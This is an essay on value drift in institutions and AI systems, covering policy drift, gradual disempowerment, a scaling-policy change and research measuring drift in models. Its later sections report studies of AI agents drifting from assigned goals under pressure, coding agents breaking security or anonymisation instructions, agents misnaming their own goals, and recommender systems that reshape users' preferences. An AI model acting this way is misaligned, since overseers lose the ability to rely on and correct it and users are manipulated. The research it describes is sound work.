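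Merton and Nguyen both describe changes in what people care about at work. The officials and deans have minds, so it is clear how their values could drift. Whether the organisation's values drift with theirs depends on whether it has corporate attitudes. Nguyen suspects that this requirement is too strict, since some loosely organised communities seem to have values without being cohesive enough to be agents. List's common attitudes could explain how. For example, the birdwatchers of a county may all value leaving nests undisturbed, and rely on one another to do so, without having a committee.

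### Rules that stay fixed while the world moves

An institution's effects can also change when neither its rules nor anybody's values have changed. The political scientist Jacob Hacker, in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), called this policy drift, meaning that a policy's effects change because circumstances do, while its formal structure stays much the same.

The United States federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. The official consumer price index for that month was 215.351, and by July 2025 it had reached 323.048, a rise of 50 per cent. To buy what it bought in 2009, the minimum wage would have had to rise to:

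$$7.25 \times \frac{323.048}{215.351} \approx 10.88$$

In July 2025, $7.25 bought about what $4.83 had bought sixteen years earlier. Many states have set higher minimums, so the federal minimum matters most in those that haven't.

The wage law is like the thermostat with the ageing sensor. It still requires $7.25 an hour, but a dollar buys less than it used to. If the law embodies the value of protecting low-paid workers, it now does so less well, even though nobody has amended it and it would be strange to say that its preferences have changed.

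Someone may still have chosen the result. Hacker stressed that opponents of a policy can let it decay by blocking attempts to update it, which is often easier than repealing it. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the minimum wage in stages to $15, but the Senate never voted on it. Some legislators believed that a higher minimum would cost jobs, and others may have been glad to see the existing one lose value. We can't learn from the price index alone how many were in each group. To find out whether Congress's values changed, we would have to compare what its members wanted in 2009 with what they want now.

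*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a possible change of this kind on a much larger scale. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The paper argues that these systems also serve people because they need them. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that relies on soldiers has to consider whether they will obey. If AI systems came to do most of the work, including governing and fighting, these reasons would weaken.

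The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Each company and ministry could replace its staff with AI just to save money. The researchers compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and often treat them worse. They add that economic and political systems influence each other, so a company that no longer needed workers could use its wealth to lobby for weaker labor protections.

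One objection is that institutions already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do rather well in most rich democracies, but they vote, and they belong to families and parties whose other members work, so their case doesn't show that voting alone would be enough. Norway is a better counterexample. It has a lot of oil and treats its citizens well, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that if a society secured control of its institutions early enough, it could keep them serving people whose labour they no longer needed.

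If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people may have misread what their institutions value. Suppose a state provided schools only because it needed skilled workers. On the behavioural view, it never valued education for its citizens' sake, just as the delivery robot never valued the right address if it was only ever heading for red doors. While the state needed those workers, both goals led to the same policy. If the workers were replaced, the goals would lead to different policies, and the state might close the schools without any drift in its values.

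### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of its models. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The news site Semafor reported that month that under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

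Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, the rest would continue, less careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up more dangerous than if Anthropic had carried on. Critics objected that a pledge to pause is worth having only if it holds when pausing hurts the company, and that pausing hurts because of competition. They could also point out that the company earns more by continuing.

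Anthropic defends dropping the pledge by pointing to its circumstances, saying that its rivals were advancing quickly and no agreement obliged them to stop if it did. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. Its beliefs may also have changed. A company could reasonably have hoped in 2023 that others would copy its pledge or that governments would turn it into law, and have given up that hope by 2026. If Anthropic had always valued the pledge as a means of preventing a catastrophe, and came to believe that it no longer worked, then it would have given up the rule for the sake of its purpose. That would be the opposite of Merton's displacement of goals, in which officials like those who refused Balchen keep a rule even when it defeats its purpose.

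The critics' explanation fits the same events. The TVA also made concessions so that it could survive to do good, and each probably seemed reasonable at the time. A company that had gradually come to value being at the frontier for its own sake would find the argument about careless rivals very persuasive, and its staff could accept that argument sincerely. Surveying the staff wouldn't settle whether this had happened, because they might all care about safety as much as before even though the company's attitude had shifted.

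If a pledge binds a company regardless of what its rivals do, outsiders can rely on it without trusting the company's judgement. Anthropic's old policy was meant to provide that kind of reliability, and the new one provides less of it, whatever the motives for the change. Anthropic might still value keeping its word and have judged that something else mattered more.

The new policy makes the two explanations easier to tell apart, because it implies that Anthropic might still pause if it had a significant lead. If Anthropic gained such a lead and carried on without adequate safeguards, it could no longer blame its rivals, and the critics would have good evidence that its values had changed.

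## What value drift means without preferences

Critics who think Anthropic's values drifted between 2023 and 2026 have to show more than a dropped pledge. They have to say who held the values on both dates, such as the company or its staff, since the staff may have changed less than the company. They need evidence of what that holder valued in 2023 and in 2026, and a way to compare the two. They also need a standard for judging the change a loss, because otherwise Anthropic can reply that it learned something.

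Any claim of value drift needs four things: a bearer that lasts through the change, the values it has at each time, a way to compare them, and a standard that separates drift from learning. We rarely notice these requirements when we say a friend's values have changed, because she is obviously the same person as last year, she can tell us what she cares about, and she has her own opinion of whether she has changed for the better. A system without preferences has no such opinion, and it may be hard to say what its values are or even which system has them.

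LessWrong defines *value drift* as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often in ways that nobody originally intended. This definition doesn't include a standard for judging the change. Few people at twenty intend to have the values they will hold at forty, and many are later glad to have them.

### Which system has changed, and since when

Whether a language model's values drift during a long conversation can depend on what we treat as the bearer of those values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed two models once, at the start of a 100-turn conversation, to express either strong benevolence or its opposite. Their answers gradually moved towards neutral, slightly faster after the negative instruction. This was value drift if the bearer is the character that the instruction created. If the bearer is instead the network, its values may not have changed at all, because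 a conversation doesn't alter its parameters, and we could even say that it was returning to its usual behaviour.

*Model vs. User* (2026) reports a similar fading when nobody had told the model what to value. The model expressed some value strongly at first, reflecting its own bias, and then settled at a milder level closer to what the user's side favoured. An average over the whole conversation can hide this change, because a model that expressed a value strongly for only a few turns may appear to have kept to it throughout.

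A population can also hold values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, individual personas rarely drifted, but their society did not keep its intended values, partly because many personas meant to be moderate ended up nearer the traditional end of the scale.

Researchers sometimes use "drift" for a difference that doesn't involve change over time. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measures "drift" as the distance between the values a model states and the values its dialogue expresses in the same scenario. A shopkeeper who praises honesty and short-changes a customer the same afternoon is a hypocrite, but his values may not have drifted. To show that they had, we would need to compare how he treats customers now with how he treated them in the past.

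### The apartment building and the hash check

Vladimir Nesov compared looking for drift in a system without values to asking whether his apartment building fails a hash check. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file will almost certainly change the code, so someone who wrote down the code last year can compute it again today to find out whether the file is intact. An apartment building isn't a file, so it can neither pass nor fail the check.

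A building can depart from its plans even though it has no preferences. If the plans show a supporting wall on the ground floor and a shopkeeper has knocked it down to make room for more shelves, an inspector can identify the missing wall by comparing the building with the plans.

The analogy therefore supports only the claim that a system which values nothing cannot lose values of its own. We may still have a standard to judge the system by, in a drawing, a law or the minds of the tenants. Nesov could accept this and add that the missing wall is a problem for the tenants' values, not the building's. Someone who thinks people can build values into things would say instead that the building used to embody safety and no longer does.

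The comparison is also odd for language models, because a model's parameters are a file. Its developers can detect any change to the file by computing a hash, but they would learn little about the model's values. Training that only corrected the model's spelling would change the hash, and a model with the same hash can behave very differently when someone changes the software around it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could fix a society's values for millions of years, describes a related limit of digital error correction. It can ensure that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't protect against changes that result from processing data correctly. A man with a perfect memory may come to despise his neighbours after reading one newspaper for a year, even though his memory has worked correctly throughout. The report adds that most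 goals refer to other concepts, and that it's unclear what happens to a goal when those concepts shift. For example, a charity founded to help "the poor of the parish" faces this problem if the government abolishes parishes.

### One change and four answers

Suppose a hospital has a pure predictor that uses case notes to name which of two treatments, A or B, will probably get the patient home sooner. To monitor it, the staff run it on the same 200 old cases every month. It names A in 140 cases (70 per cent) in January and 110 (55 per cent) in June.

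The staff could measure this change in several ways. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the two shares:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.55 - 0.70| + |0.45 - 0.30|\big) = 0.15$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly January's shares would predict June's answers:

$$0.55 \ln\frac{0.55}{0.70} + 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.30} \approx 0.05 \text{ nats}$$

Both numbers would be zero if the shares had stayed the same, even if the predictor had switched from A to B for thirty patients and from B to A for thirty others. The staff should therefore also compare the answers case by case.

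Whether the predictor's values have drifted depends on what drift means for a system without preferences. Nesov's position is that it means nothing, which follows if values require preferences. The predictor ranks no outcomes, so it had no values in January and has none now. On this view, the hospital's supplier could truthfully answer a complaint by saying that its product has no values to drift, but that answer would not help the patients.

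Many researchers use "drift" to mean a measured change in behaviour. In this sense the predictor has drifted by 0.15, and we can say so without settling whether it values anything. But the number would be the same whether the predictor had become better or worse. The developers might have added data from a large trial in March showing that B gets people home sooner than doctors had thought, or someone might have entered the recovery times for B in the wrong units. Total variation also doesn't give the direction of the change, since it would still be 0.15 if the share for A had risen to 85 per cent.

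We could instead define drift as departure from an assigned purpose. The hospital wants to know which treatment gets patients home sooner, so a change in the predictor is drift if it makes the predictor worse at identifying that treatment. By this definition, the change after the mistake with the units is drift, but the change after the trial in March isn't. This fits the view that people can build values into things, and it is close to what engineers mean when they say a thermostat has drifted.

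But an assigned purpose can be bad. Suppose the trial was sound and B does get people home sooner, but more of them relapse within a year. The predictor then serves its purpose better in June than in January, but patients do worse if their doctors follow it. A fourth answer is that drift is departure from what the people affected would endorse, and these patients would have good reason to object.

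The table shows what each answer implies about the same fall from 70 to 55 per cent.

| What drift means | B is quicker, with no drawback | B is quicker, but more patients relapse | B only looks quicker because of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, without preferences | No drift | No drift | No drift |
| Measured change | Drift of 0.15 | Drift of 0.15 | Drift of 0.15 |
| Departure from assigned purpose | No drift | No drift | Drift |
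| Departure from what patients would endorse | No drift | Drift | Drift |

If value drift is a change that counts as a loss by some standard, then a measured change is only evidence of drift. The last two answers each use a standard that belongs to other people, which seems acceptable as long as we say whose it is. "The predictor has drifted from what the hospital wanted" is a clear claim that the staff can check, whereas "the predictor's values have drifted" suggests a loss to the predictor.

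### What moves a model's answers in training

*Value Drifts* tracks a model's stances through post-training and shows how easily developers can cause a measured change without intending one. The researchers asked every saved version of a model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They collected five answers to each question and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

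Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a collection of synthetic examples, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, but that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the positions most common in the training examples. About 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca are supportive.

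People made these collections to teach models to follow instructions, and presumably nobody picked one for its opinions on immigration. The third answer is therefore little help in judging the change, because nobody assigned the model a purpose that it could depart from. The fourth answer is hard to apply because the people affected disagree about immigration, so a change that some of them would endorse will look like drift to others.

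After fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The researchers found that this changed the stances much less than fine-tuning did, and they suspected that the two answers in a typical pair differ more in style than in values. To test this, they made pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. Support for immigration then rose by 0.53 with one common training method, but hardly changed with another that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

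With one of the three methods the researchers tried, ordinary pairs raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 0.27, nearly twice the change in the hospital's predictor. The researchers describe the changes from ordinary pairs as minimal, which is generous. Whether 0.27 is small depends on what the model is for and who will rely on it.

### Telling drift from noise

A language model may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday even if nobody has changed it. Kaplan (2026) borrows methods from laboratory measurement to account for this variation in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He runs the same model on the same questions twice and checks that the measured drift is close to zero. On questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would accept more access than its task needs, two runs of an unchanged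 model typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

Kaplan also calculates that the smallest drift a test would detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. If the hospital's predictor answers partly at random, and independently each time, the smallest change that the 200 cases could reliably reveal would be about 13 points, so a fall of 15 would probably be real. With only 50 cases, the threshold would be about 27 points, and the same fall might easily be chance.

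A comparison also needs a suitable baseline. Kaplan deliberately caused drift by training models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some of them subtly harmful. He then compared each model mainly with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions, rather than with the original model. Even harmless training can change a model's behavior, so this comparison separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of training itself.

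Qwen3.5-9B can answer with or without reasoning. After training in which three quarters of the answers were harmful, it gave the desired answer about self-interest only 1 point less often than the copy trained on correct advice, too small a difference to detect. When Kaplan turned the reasoning off, the model gave the desired answer 30 points less often, although its parameters, and therefore the hash of its file, were unchanged. On new medical questions, it gave harmful advice 2 per cent of the time with reasoning and 42 per cent without.

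Kaplan concludes that the drift was present all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. Measurements of the network's internal activity support his conclusion, since they shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. We might compare the model to a man who was polite last year whether or not he counted to ten before speaking, but is now rude unless he counts. Something about him has changed, even if his friends only hear him after he has counted.

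But the model may not be restraining itself as the man does. Kaplan also filled the space for reasoning with meaningless text, and this seemed to hide about half as much drift as real reasoning did, although he is less certain of this estimate. So at least part of the effect doesn't come from the model reconsidering its first answer. On the behavioural view, the safest conclusion is that a claim about a model's values has to specify the model's settings. For example, a company that tests a model with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money hasn't tested the model as sold.

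### Agents that depart from an assigned goal

Studies of "goal drift" use the third answer, departure from an assigned purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent the models news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as client complaints about low profits, but never told them to change goals. They adopt Daniel Dennett's intentional stance and make no claims about what goes on inside the models.

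Their main score compares the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal under pressure, $\phi_e$, with the share it invests that way when left alone, $\phi_b$:

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If an agent invests 80 per cent in line with its goal when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its score is 0.2. An agent that invests more in line with its goal under pressure scores 0. Unlike total variation, the score has a built-in standard.

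Agents that were simply told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure to cut emissions. They did much better when the instructions added that profit was their "one and only goal". The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

The agents that drifted probably had not come to care about something else. Some had pursued a temporary goal and then failed to return to their main one. Arike and colleagues replaced everything such agents had written during the temporary phase with random strings, and found that the more random text an agent had in its history, the worse it later did. This suggests that the agents were partly copying whatever they appeared to have done before. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence is tentative,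 but imitation would explain the drift without any change in preferences.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, these showed no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a fund from an older model that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

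In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal itself from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit. A system can depart from its purpose without changing, as the minimum wage does when it stays at $7.25 while prices rise. A measure of change in behaviour would miss this.

The same researchers also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients first. The simulation pressured it to treat the sickest first instead, through messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients. An agent that moves a dying uninsured woman ahead of an insured man with a sprained wrist has drifted by the researchers' measure, but improved by the standard of what patients would endorse.

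Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found such cases in ordinary programming. In one experiment, the agent's instructions required it to make a payment service faster by skipping a security check, while comments in the code gave arguments for security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it broke the instruction in every run. When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. Less reassuringly, Grok Code Fast 1 under pressure sometimes broke an instruction to anonymise users' data, which is drift by either standard.

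GPT-5 mini's behavior might be a sign of stable values. If an employee increasingly ignores an order to leave the safe unlocked, we would not say that she is losing her principles. But her employer may have had a good reason for the order, and Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such an agent by planting false security warnings in the code. So it matters when an agent departs from its assigned purpose, even if it seems to have the better values, because people need to know whether it will do what they ask.

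### Whether values are things that can drift

Gordon Seidoh Worley, another LessWrong contributor, thinks the idea of value drift rests on a misleading metaphor. We talk as if values were objects that people possess and that slowly float from place to place. According to Worley, people only ever value particular things at particular moments, and what we call their values are patterns we later notice in their behavior. Saying that values drift is then like saying that drawings of continents drift. If this is right, drift is no more puzzling in a machine than in a person, because in neither case are values objects that can move.

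Worley also concluded that effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, hold their values because of the conditions of their lives. If those conditions change, Worley would let the values change too.

One reader objected that every value has causes, so we cannot decide whether to keep a value on the grounds that it has causes. That seems right. A woman may oppose cruelty only because her parents raised her to, but that gives her no reason to be relaxed about becoming cruel. Another reader objected that the argument would equally show that nobody has beliefs and that nothing has a colour.

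The metaphor of continents also helps Worley less than it seems to. Drawings of continents don't move by themselves, but we have to redraw them because the land moves. Patterns can change in the same way. If walkers avoid a puddle for a few winters, the path across a field shifts and old maps of it become wrong. We can say this without treating the path as anything more than where people walk. Worley's account may be just what we need for a system without preferences, because a pattern in a predictor's outputs can change measurably even if the predictor has nothing we would call a value.

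Another reply was that people who worry about drift are worried about idealised values, which are what someone would value after learning and thinking more. On this view, a person who changes her mind because of a new moral argument moves closer to her idealised values, which stay the same. Drift happens only when the idealised values themselves change, as they may if a cosmic ray damages her brain or a hacker alters an AI system. Worley answered that idealised values are even further from anything we can observe than ordinary values are, which makes them a risky basis for decisions.

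Worley is right that nobody can observe idealised values directly, but without something like them it's hard to say why the cosmic ray is worse than the argument. The hospital's predictor has no values to idealise, but the patients do, which makes the fourth answer more plausible. A patient may reject treatment B on first hearing because the name sounds unpleasant. Her objection matters only if she would still hold it once she understood how likely she was to relapse.

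In a later discussion, someone worried that living in the San Francisco Bay Area was making them care less about extreme inequality. They saw it every day and no longer felt the old frustration, which seemed to them more like getting used to it than changing their mind. Worley suggested that their values hadn't really changed, because otherwise they wouldn't be worried. That is a good point about someone partway through a change, but someone who had finished changing wouldn't worry, so a lack of worry is no evidence that nothing has been lost.

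### Three signs of drift

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses how to distinguish drift from learning in an AI system that interprets an institution's goals. Such a system has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns may change its judgements. The report gives three reasons to suspect that the system has drifted.

One sign is that the system now has a preference that contradicts its original values so plainly that any sensible listener would recognise the contradiction. The system itself doesn't have to judge anything. If a ticket seller's rules promise at most four tickets per customer and its program starts selling forty, a fan can point out the contradiction. The same sign works for the hospital's predictor if we look at its outputs instead of its preferences. But the sign is useful only when somebody wrote the values down clearly, and the cases people argue about are usually ones that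 whoever wrote them didn't foresee.

Another test for drift uses an earlier version of the system that hasn't yet learned the new information. Someone gives it a short but faithful summary of what the better-informed version wants. If it is confident that the better-informed version has broken a rule that the earlier version never wanted broken, that suggests drift. Developers can easily run this test on a saved copy of a language model. But the test assumes that the earlier version wanted the rule kept. A saved copy of the predictor would have no objection of its own to June's answers and could at most estimate whether the hospital's managers would object.

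This sign may also raise false alarms. The doctor who came to think patients should decide for themselves would fail the test, because his younger self might be sure he had abandoned a principle. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges the wider danger that an institution could use such methods to prevent changes that come from reflection, including some it should welcome.

The remaining sign is that the system's judgements depend on something that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order in which it received the arguments. Outsiders can test for this by giving copies of the system the same evidence in different orders. But the report adds that the copies themselves must judge what ought to be irrelevant. Otherwise the test would often mislead, because order sometimes matters, as when an apology means less after a lawsuit than before one.

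Probability theory can sometimes determine what should be irrelevant to a pure predictor, which has no preferences about this itself. Suppose the predictor starts with even odds that A is quicker than B. One trial triples the odds and another, independent trial halves them. The predictor should end with odds of 3 to 2 whichever trial it reads first, and if it doesn't, it has made a mistake by the rules of its task. There is no comparable rule for the order in which a court or a chatbot should hear arguments about euthanasia, so someone has to judge, and a system without preferences can't do that for itself.

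A system can have a view of its own change without being a good judge of it. Kaplan refuses to rely on a model's description of itself, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the description. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end which goal they were following, those that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong one. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' awareness of their own behaviour shifted when training made them misaligned, and shifted again when further training realigned them.

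These reports tend to follow the behaviour, so they are useful evidence that something has changed, but they are poor evidence about whether the change was a loss. An agent that now says its goal is profit will see nothing wrong with investing for profit, so someone who remembers the original instructions has to point out that they were different.

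## Letting individuals' values drift under an overseer with stable values

An agent whose goal has changed often can't tell that anything has been lost, so someone else has to remember the original goal. Vladimir Nesov imagined a single agent in charge of the whole world that could do this. It would work for human values that never drift, while individual people's values could change fairly freely. He presented the idea only as a possibility, in a few sentences of a forum reply, and left out most of the steps.

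The argument's premise is that agents preserve their goals mainly because doing so helps them achieve those goals. Nesov thinks this reason no longer applies to people in a world that one agent fully controls. If so, most of the case against drift in individual people's values no longer applies either, and drift may even be good for them. The reason still applies to the controlling agent, so it must keep its own values fixed. It can then make sure that people's drift, taken as a whole, doesn't "descend into madness".

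### Why agents guard their goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced system with goals would try to protect them. He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Before the change, the agent can foresee that its altered self would destroy books, so it has a reason to resist, even if nobody gave it the aim of staying the same. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom also listed keeping one's goals, along with staying alive and acquiring resources, among the means that agents with very different ends would share.

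The reason can be a strong one. Suppose Mati Roy's malaria campaigner plans to give £1,000 a year for twenty years, but before each gift after the first there is a 10 per cent chance that she loses interest for good. The total she can expect to give, in pounds, is:

$$1000 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{19}) \approx 8784$$

More than half of the £20,000 will probably never reach anyone with malaria. Given her present values, she would have strong reason to protect her interest, for example by signing a binding pledge.

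Instrumental convergence gives agents a general reason to keep their goals, but other reasons can outweigh it, and Bostrom allowed for such exceptions. For example, a smuggler who sincerely came to value keeping promises might find better partners and make more money, so self-interest could give him a reason to become less selfish.

### What changes when one agent runs the world

If an overseer will eradicate malaria whatever the campaigner does, her loss of interest does no harm by the standard of her old values. Nesov argues more generally that an all-powerful agent can decide what is useful to the people in its world, so it can make hoarding useless. He says it can "break Moloch's back", where Moloch is forum slang for competition that makes everyone give up things they value. For example, a shopkeeper who would like to close on Sundays may have to open because her rivals do. An overseer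 could close all the shops on Sundays, and ruthless people would no longer outcompete those with gentle values.

The argument works less well for goals that only one person can achieve. A father may want his daughter to grow up happy and want to raise her himself. If he lost interest in her, an overseer could find her excellent carers, but it couldn't give her a devoted father without changing him back, so he still has an instrumental reason to keep himself from losing his love for her.

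Roy's other reason was that most people want to keep their fundamental values for their own sake. Nesov calls this expectation shaky because he thinks it rests mostly on the instrumental argument. But Harry Frankfurt's account of caring, on which people who care about something want to go on wanting it, supports the expectation independently. The father could be offered a drug that would end his love for his daughter, with a guarantee that others would look after her perfectly. Most fathers would refuse, and their reason couldn't be worry about her care.

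Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for causes, such as the fight against malaria, and weakest for personal attachments. He could accept this, because he claims only that human values, properly understood, might not favour preserving each person's values. They might still favour preserving some of them, so an overseer could protect a father's love for his child while letting his politics change.

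If the campaigner's values drift, the overseer still eradicates malaria, but nobody is powerful enough to correct the overseer or finish its work if its own values drift. The overseer also has to rank outcomes and act on the ranking. A disinterested predictor could forecast that people's values were about to collapse, but by itself it would not intervene.

### Personal agents, or no oversight at all

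Nesov also considered a world in which the dominant AI systems have no preferences. He expected that some people would then set up small agents of their own, just to manage their values. The effort this takes is the "overhead" he said avoiding drift might involve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how hard such an agent's job would be. Alice has health problems, and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Refusing could protect her from a weak moment, but she may have changed her mind for a good reason, perhaps because a new doctor told her that the diet was doing no good. To tell the difference, the assistant needs the same kind of judgement as Nesov's overseer, although its mistakes would affect only Alice.

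Personal agents would not end competition either. Without an overseer, ruthless shopkeepers would still drive out gentle ones, and the malaria campaigner would have the same reason as before to protect her interest. So the argument that drift is harmless under an overseer doesn't support leaving people's values unchecked when there is no overseer.

Nesov offers another reason to let individuals' values drift. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. He suggests that living through such a process may be better than being manipulated into following its conclusions. This argument has some force, because if an AI system told a woman that she would become a Buddhist after a thousand years of thought, and then steered her into Buddhism, she would have the conclusion without the understanding.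 But values can also drift without reflection. A man who spends ten years talking to a flattering chatbot may end up with new values he has never thought about.

Nesov adds that the concept of values may not matter much for people whose values drift unchecked. That is harder to accept, because these people would still love their children and believe in causes, and could still lose both.

### Coming to value something new

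So far the argument shows at most that some drift would do no harm. To show that drift can be good, we need cases in which someone is right to acquire new values.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) calls such cases aspiration. She contrasts them with self-cultivation, as when a woman who already values her health joins a gym hoping to come to like exercise. Her values don't change, because liking exercise only serves a value she already has. An aspirant, by contrast, might sign up for a music class because she suspects there is something in the music that she can't yet hear. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning that part of it makes sense to her now, but only the person she is trying to become will see all of it.

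Callard answers a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's new love of music follows from values she already has, she hasn't created anything new in herself. If it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to her rather than something she did. Callard reverses the usual order of authority by making the later self the standard. The student's efforts go well or badly according to how close they bring her to hearing what her later self would hear. This doesn't require the future to influence the past, because the student's present desires cause her to practise and the later self only determines what counts as getting it right.

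*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of the book in which the chapter appears, finds this theory "more baffling than enlightening". It objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. That seems fair, since most people who take up music enjoy some of it from the start. But the review accepts that Callard is describing something real. People do work to acquire values that they couldn't have fully defended beforehand, and an overseer that treated every departure from someone's present values as a loss would have to stop them.

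Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how to make a decision that will change one's values. He wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. As Pettigrew explains in a later blog post, he thinks a person in this position should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves who value different things. Her choice should then go by a weighted average of their values. Leaving out past selves, the value of an option is:

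$$V = w\,u_{\text{now}} + (1 - w)\,u_{\text{later}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the present self, and each $u$ is how highly the present or future self rates the option. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to emigrate. She now rates staying at 6 and leaving at 4. If she stays, she will still rate staying at 6, but if she leaves, she will come to love her new country and rate having left at 9. If her present and future selves have equal weight, leaving scores 6.5 and staying 6, so she should go, even though she now prefers to stay. If her present self has a weight above 0.6, she should stay.

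The averages make sense only if we can compare one self's 9 with another self's 6, which is as hard as comparing two people's ratings. Counting future selves is also dangerous. A pill that made the woman rate any life at 10 would raise the score for staying to 8 and the score for leaving to 7, so with equal weights she should stay and take the pill. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to give less weight to selves that come about in the wrong way, which requires knowing which ways are wrong.

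### An AI system that can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues study this danger in a mathematical model. In the standard model of an AI system that makes a series of choices, each action $a_t$ moves the world from one state $s_t$ to the next, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and they let the system's actions change it. Many ways of scoring the system over $H$ steps then have this form:

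$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The difficulty is to decide which $\theta$ to use. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob rates being shown them at −100 each time, and the converted Bob rates it at +100. Suppose both rate doing nothing at 0, and the system shows Bob conspiracy theories ten times in a row. The natural Bob would score this policy at −1,000 and the converted Bob at +1,000. If we instead ask Bob at each step how he feels about that step, the score is:

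$$-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$$

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction from moment to moment will therefore convert him, although he didn't want it to. Carroll and colleagues think that systems trained by reinforcement learning to recommend videos or articles work in much the same way, because they learn from what users click on at the time.

They compare eight ways of scoring the system. The table shows what each implies for a Bob who has not yet been converted, over ten steps, with doing nothing set at 0.

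| Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Convert him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Convert him | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Bob at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in early values |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on doing better than that |
| Bob at each moment, with no influence on his values allowed | Do nothing | May allow hardly any action |
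| Bob now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Overlooks later harm |
| One Bob, chosen as the right judge | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Every Bob he might become, with a veto for each | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Nesov's overseer with fixed values is closest to the method that picks one judge. But a person's values can still change when the judge's values are fixed. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. If his original ambition is the standard, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then rate his life at −10 at every step.

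The most cautious method gives every Bob a veto. It allows a policy only if each person Bob might become considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Both Bobs might welcome help with their tax returns, so the system could offer that. But Carroll and colleagues admit that in many cases no policy would pass, and that it may then be worth asking whether anyone should build the system.

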